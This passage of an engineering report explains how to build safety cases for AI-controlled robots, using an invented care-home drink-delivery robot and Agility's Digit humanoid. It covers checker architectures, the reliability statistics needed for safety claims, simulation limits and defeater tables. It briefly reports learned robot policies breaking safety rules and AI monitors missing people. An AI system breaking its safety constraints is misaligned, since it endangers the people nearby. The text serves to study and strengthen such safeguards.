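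Kim and colleagues also consider how the gates could obstruct each other. In their example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks in. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan, and the robot would freeze, still holding the pan. They suggest translating the danger into limits that the action gate can enforce. The robot would slow down, keep 1.0 m from the child instead of the 0.3 m that is enough to avoid a collision, and put the pan somewhere further away. It would stop only if it could not keep 1.0 m from the child.

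This is a sensible idea, but the added distance can be too large for a narrow building. Adding the same 0.7 m to the care-home robot's separation distance would prevent it from moving whenever anyone was closer than 1.22 m. It could never carry tea past anyone in the 2 m corridor, where the gap is at most 0.9 m. Lidded cups would protect residents better than the larger distance.

The paper argues for a design but reports no experiment showing that the design reduces harm. It also acknowledges that the gates may not be independent. If one language model screens another's plans, both may have learned from the same data and miss the same dangers. A safety case should therefore treat the decision gate as an unproven aid until tests show how often it misses dangers that the planner also missed. It can make a much stronger claim for the action gate, as long as that gate's software is simple and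 the planner cannot bypass it.

### Training the model to be safe

Developers can also try to make the large model itself behave safely. SafeVLA, one of the models in the survey by Xu and colleagues, takes this approach. Its developers used constrained reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out actions in simulation and receives a reward *R* for completing tasks and a separate cost *C* for unsafe events. Training looks for the behaviour with the highest average *R* whose average *C* stays below a limit *L*. In practice, a program maximises

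*R* − *λ*(*C* − *L*)

and raises the penalty *λ* whenever the cost is above the limit.

The advantage over one fixed penalty is that developers don't have to guess in advance how heavily to penalise a collision, a choice that matters a great deal. In the indoor task that Corsi and colleagues used, the robot lost 0.2 points for a collision and 0.01 for each step, so the direct penalty for a collision equalled that for a delay of 20 steps, or five seconds. A collision also ended the attempt and forfeited the one point for arriving, which made the total loss much larger. Even so, the trained robots sometimes broke the safety rules when nothing else restrained them.

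A limit on average cost constrains only the average across the scenes that developers chose for training. Suppose the limit is one spill per 1,000 drinks, and the model meets it exactly. The home serves 160 hot drinks a day, so the robot would spill one about every six days. All the spills might happen to the same resident, whose tremor did not appear in the training data. Kim and colleagues add that catastrophic failures rarely appear in real training data, and that no separate mechanism blocks the movement when the trained model is wrong.

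Safety training can help with hazards for which nobody has written a rule. A model that has learned from many examples to keep poisons away from food may do so with a bottle it has never encountered. A trained model also proposes fewer dangerous movements, so the checker intervenes less often and staff have less reason to bypass it. The robot's makers should use safety training for both reasons, but the claim that the robot stops before hitting a resident should depend on the checker.

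### Where the robot should end up when something goes wrong

When the robot cannot continue safely, it has to reach a minimum-risk state, the condition with the least danger that it can still achieve. For a machine bolted to a factory floor, this usually means removing the power. The same response would not always work for the care-home robot:

| Situation | Minimum-risk state | Problem with simply removing the power |
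|---|---|---|
| The planner's computer crashes in an empty corridor | Wheels locked, close to a wall | The robot may stop in the middle |
| A joint sensor fails while the arm is holding tea | Arm still, gripper closed, staff called | An arm without brakes sinks and tips the cup |
| The fire alarm sounds | In an alcove or side room, clear of the corridor | Locked wheels may block a wheelchair |
| A resident is leaning on the robot | Wheels locked, arm folded, no further movement | If the brakes need power, the robot rolls away from her |

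Some of these states can be reached only if much of the robot still works. Driving into an alcove requires steering, obstacle detection and a position on the map, any of which may have failed. The makers need to rank the options, such as an alcove if the robot can still navigate, the nearest wall if it can only detect obstacles, and an immediate halt if it can do neither. They should fit spring-loaded brakes that lock the wheels and hold the arm when the power fails, and a release handle so that a care assistant can push the robot aside.

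Robots that balance on two legs have a worse problem, because they fall when their motors lose power. A Category 0 stop cuts power immediately, while a Category 1 stop cuts it only after the machine has come to rest.

Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, shows how much harm a fall after a Category 0 stop could do. The latest version weighs 129 kg and is about 1.81 m tall, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). If its centre of gravity is at half its height, a fall to the floor releases about 1,100 joules, nearly 60 times the care-home robot's kinetic energy at top speed. It could also land on someone well over a metre away. Even a Category 1 stop is safe only if the robot comes to rest in a posture it can hold without power.

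### How Digit's safety system changed

The third generation of Agility Robotics' Digit robot had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot. Shutting down when a safety signal disappears is good practice on most machinery, because the loss may mean that something is wrong, but it made Digit fall over when radio communication with the controller failed.

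Agility Robotics next put a safety controller on board Digit. The controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs fixed programs and can intervene if the robot's main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. In March 2025, the company announced that it had also added a Category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a controlled stop if it loses communication. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports that the controller provides safety functions at performance level d.

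This arrangement follows the checker pattern and has the same limits. However reliable the controller is, its protective action may not be enough to keep someone standing beside a walking humanoid safe. Agility Robotics says this too, and has kept its deployed robots behind physical barriers.

On 15 September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot designed to work without those barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that it uses new sensors and AI to detect people, and gives visible and audible signals before it moves. MoveTheNeedle.news adds that the robot should avoid a person, stop or sit down, depending on the situation, and that its independent safety system can intervene without a cloud connection.

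Sitting is a useful minimum-risk state for a humanoid because it lowers the centre of gravity and may give the robot a posture it can keep without power. But sitting takes time and needs working legs, and the robot may be holding up to 22.7 kg or may have someone close behind it. A safety case for Digit 5 would need to show how the robot chooses between its three responses, how far away a person must be for each to work, and what happens if a leg motor fails halfway down. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are less predictable near people than similar wheeled machines and pose a bigger safety risk. A wheeled base would be the easier choice for a care home with a lift.

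### When AI becomes part of the safety function

The older safety controller ran fixed logic. Digit 5 must recognise people before it can avoid them, so a learned detector becomes part of the safety function. Agility plans to run this detection on NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer, using parts of the Halos for Robotics safety system, which NVIDIA (2026) announced on 22 June.

Halos keeps some of the fixed logic. In NVIDIA's reference design for warehouses, AI software tracks people and vehicles through cameras around the site. Another program checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and unfamiliar conditions, such as failing lights. A third combines reports from several cameras and discards old reports. A finite state machine makes the final decision. This program has a short list of states and fixed rules for moving between them, and it runs on a separate safety processor, isolated from the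 AI.

Engineers can verify the state machine thoroughly, for instance by checking that a report of a person always leads to a stop. But if the AI misses the person, the state machine receives no report and correctly does nothing. NVIDIA describes the safety processor as capable of SIL 3, a level on another reliability scale with roughly the same failure rates as performance level e. That rating does not measure how often the cameras miss somebody crouching behind a pallet.

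NVIDIA's trailer-loading example goes further by letting the AI switch off another protection. When a forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, the system mutes the forklift's own safety sensors so it can work at full speed. When a worker enters the area or the monitoring program flags poor camera conditions, the system turns the sensors back on.

Controlled muting deals with the frequent stops that tempt people to bypass safety equipment, and it is certainly better than taping over a scanner. But if the AI misses a person, muting leaves the ordinary sensors off while that person is present, whereas they would still be working if the AI could only make the machine more cautious. Suppose workers enter the loading area five times an hour while the sensors are muted, and every missed entry counts as a dangerous failure. To reach level d, the system could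 miss at most one entry in 5 million. Evidence for that figure would have to cover the cameras, the AI and the program that looks for unfamiliar conditions, all in the warehouse where they will work.

A care home should not copy this part of the design, because using cameras to mute the scanner near a dining table would make the robot move faster where residents are hardest to detect. Cameras in the corridor ceiling could usefully warn the robot about someone approaching a blind corner, because the scanner would still be on if the cameras missed that person.

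Agility recognises that AI in a safety function needs different evidence. It wants developers to measure how well their models perform, including how well the models detect their own failures, and to keep monitoring robots in service for new conditions and declining accuracy.

### Company claims and actual certificates

Readers of company announcements can easily mistake a plan for a finished assessment. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, a humanoid maker says of working safely near people, "It's a hard problem to solve, but we have solved it." The maker was referring to a robot that was still to come. In November 2026, MoveTheNeedle.news reported that this ability, which Agility calls cooperative safety, was still a development objective for Digit 5.

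Agility Robotics' *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work* says that a nationally recognised testing laboratory, one accepted by the American workplace regulator OSHA, approved an earlier Digit on a customer's production line. This is better evidence than the company's own opinion, but it covers one installation where the robot worked behind barriers, so it gives little support to a claim about Digit 5 in a shared aisle. The same page says that Agility built Digit "to comply with" standards including ISO 10218 and ISO 13849, but this describes the company's intention and does not show that Digit was certified.

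Halos is in a similar position. NVIDIA says that TÜV Rheinland, an independent testing company, inspected the safety concept for trailer loading. Such an inspection assesses the design but does not measure how often the finished system fails to detect people. NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory, accredited for AI and functional safety, that checks whether customers have integrated Halos correctly. Customers then take the laboratory's report to an outside body for final certification. This could avoid a good deal of repeated work, but NVIDIA has a commercial interest in products that use its platform, so the outside body should examine the most important evidence itself. Agility is using the laboratory to prepare for certification, which it has not yet received.

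Agility expects to give early customers access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027 and aims for general availability by the end of that year. ISO 25785-1 is still a draft, so an early certificate may have to rely on other standards. A customer who wants to remove the barriers should ask for a certificate that names Digit 5, its human detection and its response when someone comes close, and that states the conditions in which the assessor tested them.

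## Gathering evidence from tests, simulation and use

Once the makers of the care-home robot have chosen an architecture and built the machine, they must show that it meets its requirements. A tester can measure its stopping distance in an afternoon, but the reliability target is much harder to check. The target allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours, and at 4,000 hours a year the robot would need 250 years just to run that long. The makers therefore have to combine several kinds of evidence and be realistic about how much each one supports.

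### What each kind of evidence can support

| Evidence | How the makers get it | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component tests | Brake repeatedly on wet vinyl | The brakes slow the robot by at least 2 m/s² on that floor | Whether the robot brakes when it should |
| Fault injection | Unplug the scanner, freeze the camera image or crash the planner on purpose | The robot reaches a minimum-risk state after these faults | Faults nobody thought of, and hazards without a fault |
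| Contact measurements | Drive the base into a force gauge mounted on a spring | The force stays below the limit at a given speed | Whether a person would fall |
| Formal proof | Analyse the checker's logic mathematically | The checker never permits more than the speed limit for the measured distance | Whether the measured distance is right |
| Simulation | Run the software in a computer model of the home | The planner copes with many combinations of modelled conditions | Whatever the model omits |
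| Supervised trials | Let the robot work in the home beside an attendant with a stop button | The robot copes with real corridors and residents | What would have happened without the attendant |
| Field hours | Count failures in normal service | The failure rate is below a certain bound in those conditions | Whether the rate is low enough, if the hours are few |

Manufacturers can rate a laser scanner at level d without running it for millions of hours, because they know from large numbers of identical parts how often its chips and relays fail. They combine those rates with the share of faults that the scanner's self-checks catch. This method does not work for a neural network, because its weights do not wear out and its errors come from scenes its training did not prepare it for.

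If contact measurements show that fewer failures would kill someone, the robot can fail more often without exceeding the limit on deaths, so its makers need less evidence of reliability.

Supervised trials are hard to interpret because an intervention prevents anyone from seeing what the robot would have done next. Suppose the attendant presses the stop button 40 times in a month. Some of those encounters would have ended in a collision, but nobody observed which. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses the same problem for automatic braking. A safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary, so analysts have to use data logged beforehand to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the result depends on their model. The robot's makers should count an intervention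 as a failure unless the reconstruction clearly shows that the robot would have stopped by itself.

A falling number of human interventions does not necessarily mean that a robot is becoming safer. In a care home, an attendant who has got used to the robot may intervene less often. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue against basing safety claims on the trend in interventions by the human drivers of autonomous cars.

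### The verification strategy in SACE

Stage 8 of SACE covers how developers choose, justify and record this work. They begin with a verification strategy, in which they choose testing, formal verification or both, and explain how the activities together give adequate evidence. They then write a plan that lists the tests, required results, tools and test environment. As they work, they keep a log of what they did, when, who did it and what went wrong. The July 2026 revision changed the names and descriptions of the stage's documents and updated its argument pattern.

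Makers test the robot at each level of the design, from single components to the complete machine. For each safety requirement tested, the safety case needs evidence that the robot passed, that there were enough suitable test cases, and that the testing was trustworthy. Take the requirement that the robot stop before touching a person. Five hundred successful stops in front of a dummy would show that the robot passed. The makers would also have to explain why those 500 runs were enough, including how many involved doorways, wet floors and people lying down. To show that the testing was trustworthy, they would need evidence that the dummy's clothes reflect laser light as people's clothes do, and that the test robot had the same brakes as the ones on sale.

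The test log matters because testers can easily produce a clean record by leaving out awkward runs. If they repeat a run because the dummy toppled over, an assessor needs to know.

Hawkins and colleagues recommend caution with formal verification of autonomous systems and want developers to combine it with testing. Developers must show that the property they proved means the same as the safety requirement, and that the model is close enough to the real robot. The proof of the care-home robot's speed limit assumes that the brakes slow the robot at 2 m/s², so it needs support from the brake tests on wet vinyl.

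The guidance does not specify how many tests are enough. Hawkins and colleagues list the lack of accepted standards for testing autonomous systems as a difficulty. For a claimed failure rate, at least, the number of tests needed can be calculated statistically.

### Why one failure in a million hours takes 3 million to show

Let *λ* be the robot's true rate of dangerous failures per hour. If the rate is constant and failures are independent of each other, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

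e^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln 20 / *T* ≈ 3/*T*

By the statistical rule of three, the makers of the care-home robot need 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure to show that it has at most one per million hours. A single robot would take 750 years to work that many hours.

If one failure occurs, the makers have to use the chance of seeing at most one, which is e^(−*λT*)(1 + *λT*). This falls to 5% when *λT* is 4.74, so the bound rises from 3/*T* to about 4.7/*T*. Further failures raise it again:

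| Dangerous failures seen | 95% upper bound on the rate | Hours needed to show one per million | Time for one robot | Time for 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*T* | 3.0 million | 750 years | 9 months |
| 1 | 4.7/*T* | 4.7 million | 1,190 years | 14 months |
| 2 | 6.3/*T* | 6.3 million | 1,570 years | 19 months |
| 3 | 7.8/*T* | 7.8 million | 1,940 years | 23 months |

As Zhao and colleagues explain, this kind of 95% confidence means that a robot worse than the target would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. It does not mean that the robot has a 95% probability of meeting the target.

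Robots that meet the target can also fail this test. A robot that just meets it, with a true rate of one failure per million hours, has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million hours without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about one failure per 28 million hours.

A fleet of 1,000 robots would collect the hours needed in nine months, but it would have to work among 40,000 residents before anyone knew whether the robots were safe enough. If the true rate of dangerous failures were one in 100,000 hours, about 30 would happen in that time.

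The calculation can also be too optimistic, because test runs are often not independent. Driving past the same dummy 3,000 times in the same corridor is weak evidence about other people and places. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) accounts for this dependence by modelling the chance that a run fails if the previous one failed. If that chance is 90%, failures come in clusters of ten on average, and the makers need about ten times as many clean runs for the same bound, 30,000 instead of 3,000. Changing the person, place and light between runs can reduce the problem, but the makers should still check whether failures cluster.

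### What Digit's 65,000 hours show

Agility Robotics has one of the larger published records for a humanoid at work, with more than 65,000 hours of operation for Digit. The company gave the figure in its June 2026 announcement of its merger with the investment vehicle Churchill Capital Corp XI, which the trade site I-Connect007 reproduced, and said Digit accumulated the hours "through deployment commitments across nine customer facilities". Claims Journal gave the same figure in September and MoveTheNeedle.news in November, so it is probably a milestone and not a running total. The number comes from Agility in all three reports, so they do not independently confirm it.

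Even if no dangerous failure occurred in those hours, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about one failure per 22,000 hours. That rate is within performance level a, the weakest, and the makers of the care-home robot need 46 times as many hours. Agility wrote that Digit had shown it could operate "safely and reliably" but gave no count of failures. It also did not say whether the hours include time spent idle, or how they are divided between versions of the robot.

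The kind of work a robot has done matters more than the number of hours. At a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO, Digit lifts plastic bins from mobile robots onto conveyors. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* reports that it has passed that total at the site, which is good evidence that it can repeat a task in a real warehouse. But Agility Robotics kept its deployed robots behind barriers, so the 65,000 hours include almost no experience of people walking up to the robot, which the care-home robot's safety case needs most. A few hundred hours in a busy corridor would give an assessor more evidence about such encounters.

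### Adding what the makers already know

The rule of three ignores what the makers knew before the trial, but Bayesian inference can include it. The makers state how likely they think each possible failure rate is, then update those probabilities with the test results. However, they rarely have good reasons for a complete set of probabilities, and when a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the ones they guessed.

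Conservative Bayesian inference needs a less detailed statement of prior belief. The makers might state only that they are 90% confident of having reached a goal of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. The method then uses whichever set of probabilities consistent with that statement gives the most pessimistic result. If the trial has no dangerous failures, the worst case puts 90% of the probability exactly at the goal and the remaining 10% just above the target failure rate, where a robot that is not good enough is most likely to complete the trial without a dangerous failure.

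Zhao and colleagues prove this for failures per mile. In hours, with *F* as the target rate, *G* as the stricter goal and *q* as the confidence beforehand, the confidence after *T* clean hours is at least

*C* = *q*e^(−*GT*) / (*q*e^(−*GT*) + (1 − *q*)e^(−*FT*))

With a target of one in a million and a goal of one in 10 million, 95% confidence takes the following amounts of clean operation:

| Confidence beforehand that the robot meets the goal | Clean hours needed | Time for one robot |
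|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million | 820 years |
| 80% | 1.7 million | 430 years |
| 90% | 830,000 | 210 years |
| 94% | 214,000 | 54 years |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the testing of autonomous vehicles to a feasible amount. For the care-home robot, this helps only if a fleet is tested. At 90% prior confidence, a thousand robots would need about 11 weeks instead of nine months, but a single home would need 210 years, which is too long to wait. At 50%, the method requires slightly more hours than the rule of three.

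The makers must also justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, proved free of safety faults after long use. Makers can give a reasonable answer for a simple stop function, because industry has used many of them, but there is hardly any such record for a learned planner in a care home. If the makers base the 90% on simulation, they cannot count the same runs again as part of the trial.

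A failure also weakens this argument far more. Suppose the makers have 90% prior confidence, have logged 830,000 hours, and accept that the true failure rate could be as low as one in a billion. A single dangerous failure would then cut the guaranteed confidence from 95% to about 2%. An excellent robot would almost never fail, so one failure is strong evidence that the robot is not excellent.

Trial records also need enough detail, because Salako and Muhammad found that coarse failure data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. In their example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, and a coarse log would record only that four were wrong, not that two were needless interventions and two were failures to intervene when it should have.

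The care-home robot's log should record whether each error was a needless stop or a missed person, along with the conditions and the software version. Suppose the makers are 90% confident that the robot's checker stops needlessly once in 12,500 decisions and misses a person once in 10 million. They give a 10% chance to a worse case, in which it makes each kind of error once in 25,000 decisions. The total error rate is almost the same in both cases, so a log that records only "four errors" leaves their confidence in the first case at 90%. If the log also records that two of the four were missed people, that confidence falls to about 1 in 4,400.

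### Splitting the claim between the planner and the checker

Another way to reduce the testing is to divide the target between two components. Suppose the planner gives a command that would injure someone once in 1,000 hours, and the checker, which can override it, fails to do so once in 1,000 such demands. If the failures are independent, the combined rate is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a million hours

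By the rule of three, the planner needs 3,000 clean hours, which take one robot nine months. The checker needs 3,000 clean trials, or about 100 hours at two minutes each. Each bound could be wrong 5% of the time, so the makers can be at least 90% confident that both hold. To be at least 95% confident, they need about 3,700 clean hours and 3,700 clean trials, which is still far less testing than 3 million hours.

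Everything depends on independence. Suppose both components use the same camera, and one planner error in ten happens because that camera fails to pick up a person in dark clothes. The checker cannot catch these errors, since it is missing the same person. The combined rate is then about one in 10,000 hours, a hundred times the target, although each component passed its own test. If *s* is the share of planner errors with a cause that also disables the checker, the combined rate is

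1/1,000 × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/1,000)

| Share of planner errors that also disable the checker | Combined rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500,000 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 91,000 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 hours |

Using separate sensors helps keep failures independent but does not guarantee it. For example, a cleaner may blur both the camera and the scanner window by wiping them with the same greasy cloth.

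The makers cannot establish independence just by waiting for errors. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 planner errors also disable the checker, they would need about 3,000 planner errors, none of which disabled it. At one error per 1,000 hours, that again takes 3 million hours. They have to rely on the checker's separate hardware and on fault injection, where they can deliberately make the planner drive at a dummy in dim light, with dirty sensors, or with the dummy on the floor.

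These trials should concentrate on situations where the planner actually goes wrong. A checker might stop the robot correctly in 3,000 trials with a standing dummy in good light and still fail in most of the cases where it is needed. The split is probably the best way to meet the target for this robot, but the safety case should treat independence as a separate claim and support it with evidence rather than assume it.

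### When simulation counts

A thousand simulated copies of the care-home robot, running at ten times normal speed, would complete 3 million hours in 12 or 13 days. This testing would bound the failure rate of a simulated robot among simulated people, so the result applies to the real home only as far as the simulation resembles it.

Hawkins and colleagues want developers to justify this resemblance. They consider simulation useful early in development, for rare or dangerous situations, and for covering many cases quickly. They also describe in-the-loop simulation, in which real components supply some of the inputs. The care-home robot's makers could connect the real scanner to the simulated planner, so that at least the measurements include real noise and reflections.

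To validate the simulation, the makers should run the same encounters in the model and in a real corridor, choosing ones they did not use to adjust the model. They should compare the spread of the results as well as the average, because a model can be accurate about ordinary stops and still be useless for estimating rare collisions. Suppose the simulated robot stops 20 cm from a dummy on average, with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and the real one stops 17 cm away, with a standard deviation of 4 cm. The averages are close, but if the gaps are normally distributed, the real robot would hit the dummy about once in 90,000 stops and the simulated one practically never.

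Corsi and colleagues' tests of FEARL allow a rough comparison between simulation and reality. Without its shield, the indoor robot had a violation rate of at most 2.7% in simulation but collided in 5 of 18 real runs. If the true collision rate were 2.7%, five or more collisions would occur in only about one in 11,000 sets of 18 runs, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the difference. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the real robot used its own version of the system and the researchers counted collisions in the real runs rather than violations. Still, a tenfold gap is a good reason not to rely on a collision rate taken straight from a simulator. With the shield, both rates were zero, which suggests that simulation may be more dependable for simple distance rules than for a learned planner.

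Makers also need to measure how much of the operational domain their scenarios cover. Hawkins and colleagues ask for test cases that address each safety requirement, the features of the domain and their combinations, the operating scenarios, and edge cases (rare events that could have serious consequences). The care-home domain described earlier has 4,800 combinations of floor, light, door, person and time of day. A common compromise is to test every pair of values, such as wet vinyl with low sun, at least once. There are 309 pairs, and a well-chosen set of around 50 scenarios can include them all. Covering every group of three values takes at least 240 scenarios.

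A perfect score on such a measure can mislead, because it covers only the scenarios the makers listed. The sensor trolley's recordings are a useful check on that list. If 1,900 of its 2,000 real encounters resemble a tested scenario, the tests cover 95% of encounters in the corridor. At 20 encounters an hour, the robot would have one unlike any tested scenario about once an hour.

The weakest part of a simulation is its model of people. Engineers can measure friction and braking and put the results into a model, but they know much less about what a confused resident will do when a robot approaches. If the programmers assume that 95% of people in the robot's path step aside, but only 90% do, twice as many people will stay in the way as expected, and the collision rate may be twice the predicted rate.

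Replaying the movements of real residents avoids inventing their behaviour, but a recorded resident cannot react to the robot. If the robot turns left where the trolley went straight on, the replay shows the resident walking into it, when she might have stopped, grabbed the tray or fallen backwards. Salako and Muhammad describe work on autonomous cars that also models how other road users might have responded, and they warn that the answers may not be definitive.

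The makers can vary the uncertain assumptions to see how much the result changes. If the simulated robot remains safe even when nobody steps aside, the 95% figure hardly matters. If it is safe only when nearly everyone steps aside, the makers need to film how residents respond to the robot. Simulation can therefore provide good evidence that a design is unsafe, and useful evidence about how the checker responds to measured distances, but it cannot show how often the robot will hurt people in this home.

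### What a software update does to the evidence

The rule of three assumes that the robot stays the same. If the makers install a new planner after 3,000 hours without incident, those hours were all logged with the old planner, so strictly speaking *T* returns to zero.

The evidence about other parts fares differently:

| Evidence | After an update to the planner only |
|---|---|
| Brake tests and contact measurements | Still valid for the same speeds and loads |
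| Proof of the checker's speed limit | Still valid, if the update cannot alter the checker or bypass it |
| Trials of the checker | Partly valid, because the new planner may make different errors |
| Simulation of the planner | The makers must run it again, which is cheap |
| Supervised trials and field hours | Strictly valid only for the old planner |

Zhao and colleagues point out that changes to the learned core of a vehicle also change the failures that its safety subsystem has to catch. The checker's trials may therefore need repeating after the planner is updated, which is easy to overlook because the checker itself has not changed. Suppose the old care-home planner made one mistake in 1,000 hours, mostly near people who were standing, and the checker missed one in 1,000 of these mistakes. The new planner makes only one mistake in 2,000 hours, but mostly near people on the floor, and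 the checker now misses one in ten. The rate of uncaught mistakes rises fiftyfold, from one in a million hours to one in 20,000.

Zhao and colleagues accept a constant failure rate as a first approximation after small changes, if a conventional safety subsystem keeps the overall rate low. For a thoroughly retrained model or a move to a different environment, they treat the old and new failure rates as two unknowns and ask what relationship between them the makers can justify. Suppose the makers have 95% confidence in the old version and can justify 90% confidence that the update has not raised the failure rate. The remaining doubts of 5% and 10% could add up to 15%, so the makers can claim only 85% confidence in the new version until it has built up some operating hours of its own.

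To support that 90%, the makers can run the new planner on recorded sensor data and examine every command that differs from the old planner's. They can also install it on a robot where it calculates commands without controlling the wheels. Both methods will reveal obvious mistakes, but neither shows how residents respond to the new movements, because the residents are still responding to the old ones.

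New hardware also limits how much past operation counts as evidence. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that GXO's next Digit deployments will start with Digit 4 in early 2027 and move to Digit 5 when it becomes commercially available. Digit 5 has redesigned legs, carries heavier loads and is meant to work near people, so the hours Digit 4 works behind barriers will support very little of the Digit 5 safety case.

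Frequent releases also limit the evidence a fleet can provide. If the makers replace the planner every month, 1,000 care-home robots work about 333,000 hours on each version. Even a month without a dangerous failure gives an upper bound of only one in 111,000 hours on the failure rate, nine times the target. The makers could release new planners less often, or keep the checker unchanged and repeat its trials against the errors of each new planner.

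## Building, reviewing and updating the argument

The makers of the care-home robot now have a risk limit, a hazard list, requirements, a design and test results. To turn these into a safety case, they need an argument that connects them and that an outsider can challenge. They should have started drafting it when they listed the hazards, because an argument written after the robot is finished is too late to influence the design.

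### How SACE arranges the argument

The top claim in Hawkins and colleagues' pattern is that the robot is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life". They divide this claim into safety within the robot's operating context and safety outside it. The operating context consists of the operational domain, the scenarios and the tasks that the robot does on its own. The table uses the guidance's own labels.

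| Claim | Meaning in the care home | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| G0: the robot is sufficiently safe for its whole life | Each resident's risk of death stays below one in a million a year, and the makers have reduced deaths, fractures and scalds as low as reasonably practicable | G1 and G7 |
| G1: it is safe within its operating context | It is safe while delivering meals and drinks in the conditions the makers listed | G3 |
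| G3: the makers have sufficiently mitigated all hazardous scenarios | Every scenario on the list has requirements that deal with it | G4, and a justification of the requirements |
| G4: the design satisfies those requirements | The scanner, checker, brakes, arm and cups together do what the requirements demand | Tests, proofs and further requirements for each part |
| G7: it stays safe outside its operating context | It copes with a fire alarm, a power cut or a trip in the lift | Evidence that it recognises the boundary, crosses it safely and reaches a minimum-risk state |

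G4 supports G3 only if the requirements would prevent the harm. For instance, a robot moving to the wall during a fire alarm does not help if there is a chair opposite. Developers therefore have to show, for each hazardous scenario, that meeting the requirements is enough to prevent the harm.

At each level of the design below G4, engineers again provide evidence for each requirement at that level, pass the requirement down to smaller parts, or do both. For example, the whole robot has 0.2 seconds to react if it is to stop before touching a person. The engineers might allocate 80 milliseconds to the scanner, 40 to the checker and 80 to the brakes. If the only suitable brakes take 180 milliseconds, the total becomes 0.3 seconds and the separation distance at full speed grows from 1.48 to 1.72 m. The engineers must then find faster brakes or change the checker's speed limits, and must also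 look for every other claim that relied on 1.48 m. At each level they also look for dangers that the design itself has introduced, such as a tray clamp that can trap a finger.

Small black squares in the diagrams mark where the makers must separately justify confidence in something, such as the hazard list. This keeps material about reviewers' qualifications and test procedures out of the main argument.

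For G7, Hawkins and colleagues use a four-state model in which the robot is either inside or outside its operational domain, and either working autonomously or not. Most changes between states are acceptable if control is handed over in time, but the robot should never start working autonomously while it is outside its domain. For example, a care assistant might push the switched-off robot into the lift, which is outside its domain, and bump the power button. The makers need to test that the robot doesn't then resume its lunch round.

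G0 covers the robot's whole life, but SACE stops at deployment, so the makers have to add the argument about operation themselves.

### One complete branch: hot drinks do not scald residents

The branch of the argument below covers the tea. The robot and the test results are invented. Nobody can show that a scald will never happen, so the makers have replaced "do not scald" with a limit that somebody can check.

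| Element | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| H1, top goal | The robot's hot drinks cause at most one scald needing medical treatment in ten years in this home, and the makers have reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable | H2 to H7 |
| Context | 160 drinks a day in 200 ml lidded cups; 40 residents, some with tremor or dementia | Care home's records |
| Strategy | Follow the drink from the kitchen to the resident | |
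| H2 | The drink leaves the kitchen at 60 °C or less | A tray sensor that keeps the robot from leaving with a hotter drink; 200 comparisons with a probe thermometer |
| H3 | The cup leaks no more than 5 ml while the robot drives or brakes | 300 emergency stops with full cups |
| H4 | The robot lets go only when the cup stands flat, at least 10 cm from the table's edge | 1,000 placements on the home's tables, all correct |
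| H5 | A cup that falls off a table keeps its lid on | 300 drops from table height; no lid came off |
| H6 | The robot takes hot drinks only to residents who can handle them | A list that a senior carer maintains |
| H7 | No further reasonable safety measure remains | A record of the measures the makers rejected, with costs |

The makers should still look for defeaters, even though the argument looks fairly convincing. A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false despite sound evidence.

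| Defeater | Claim | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1: Kitchen staff leave a lid loose, but the tests used lids that fitted | H3 | A tray clamp that closes only over a fitted lid; it rejected all 300 loose lids in a test | Closed |
| D2: The sensor touches the cup, which is cooler than the tea | H2 | The probe showed that the sensor reads up to 4 °C low, so the makers set its limit at 56 °C | Closed |
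| D3: Thickened drinks, for people who have trouble swallowing, cling to the skin and stay hot longer | H1 | Staff carry these drinks | Closed, but it costs staff time |
| D4: A resident cannot pull wet clothing away from her skin | H1 | None that the residents accept | Open |
| D5: A resident's tremor has got worse since the carer last revised the list | H6 | Weekly review of the list | Open |
| D6: A resident is asleep when the tea arrives, or takes the lid off, and knocks the cup over after the robot has left | H1 | None yet | Open |

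"Closed" means the makers have enough evidence to judge the remaining risk from the defeater acceptable. At 95% confidence, the clamp could still accept up to 1% of loose lids. If the kitchen leaves one lid in 500 loose, at most one cup in 50,000 travels with a loose lid, or about one a year.

D4 is serious because water at 60 °C can badly burn healthy adult skin in about five seconds. A resident with thin skin who cannot stand up has less time. Serving tea at 50 °C would help a great deal, but many people will not drink it that cool.

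D6 is the hardest defeater to close. A care assistant would notice a sleeping resident and wake her or put the cup out of reach. The robot could wait for an answer and take the tea back to the kitchen if none comes, but residents who sleep through the tea round would then drink less, which is dangerous at ninety. Until the makers have a better solution, they could limit the robot's hot drinks to the dining room, where a carer is present.

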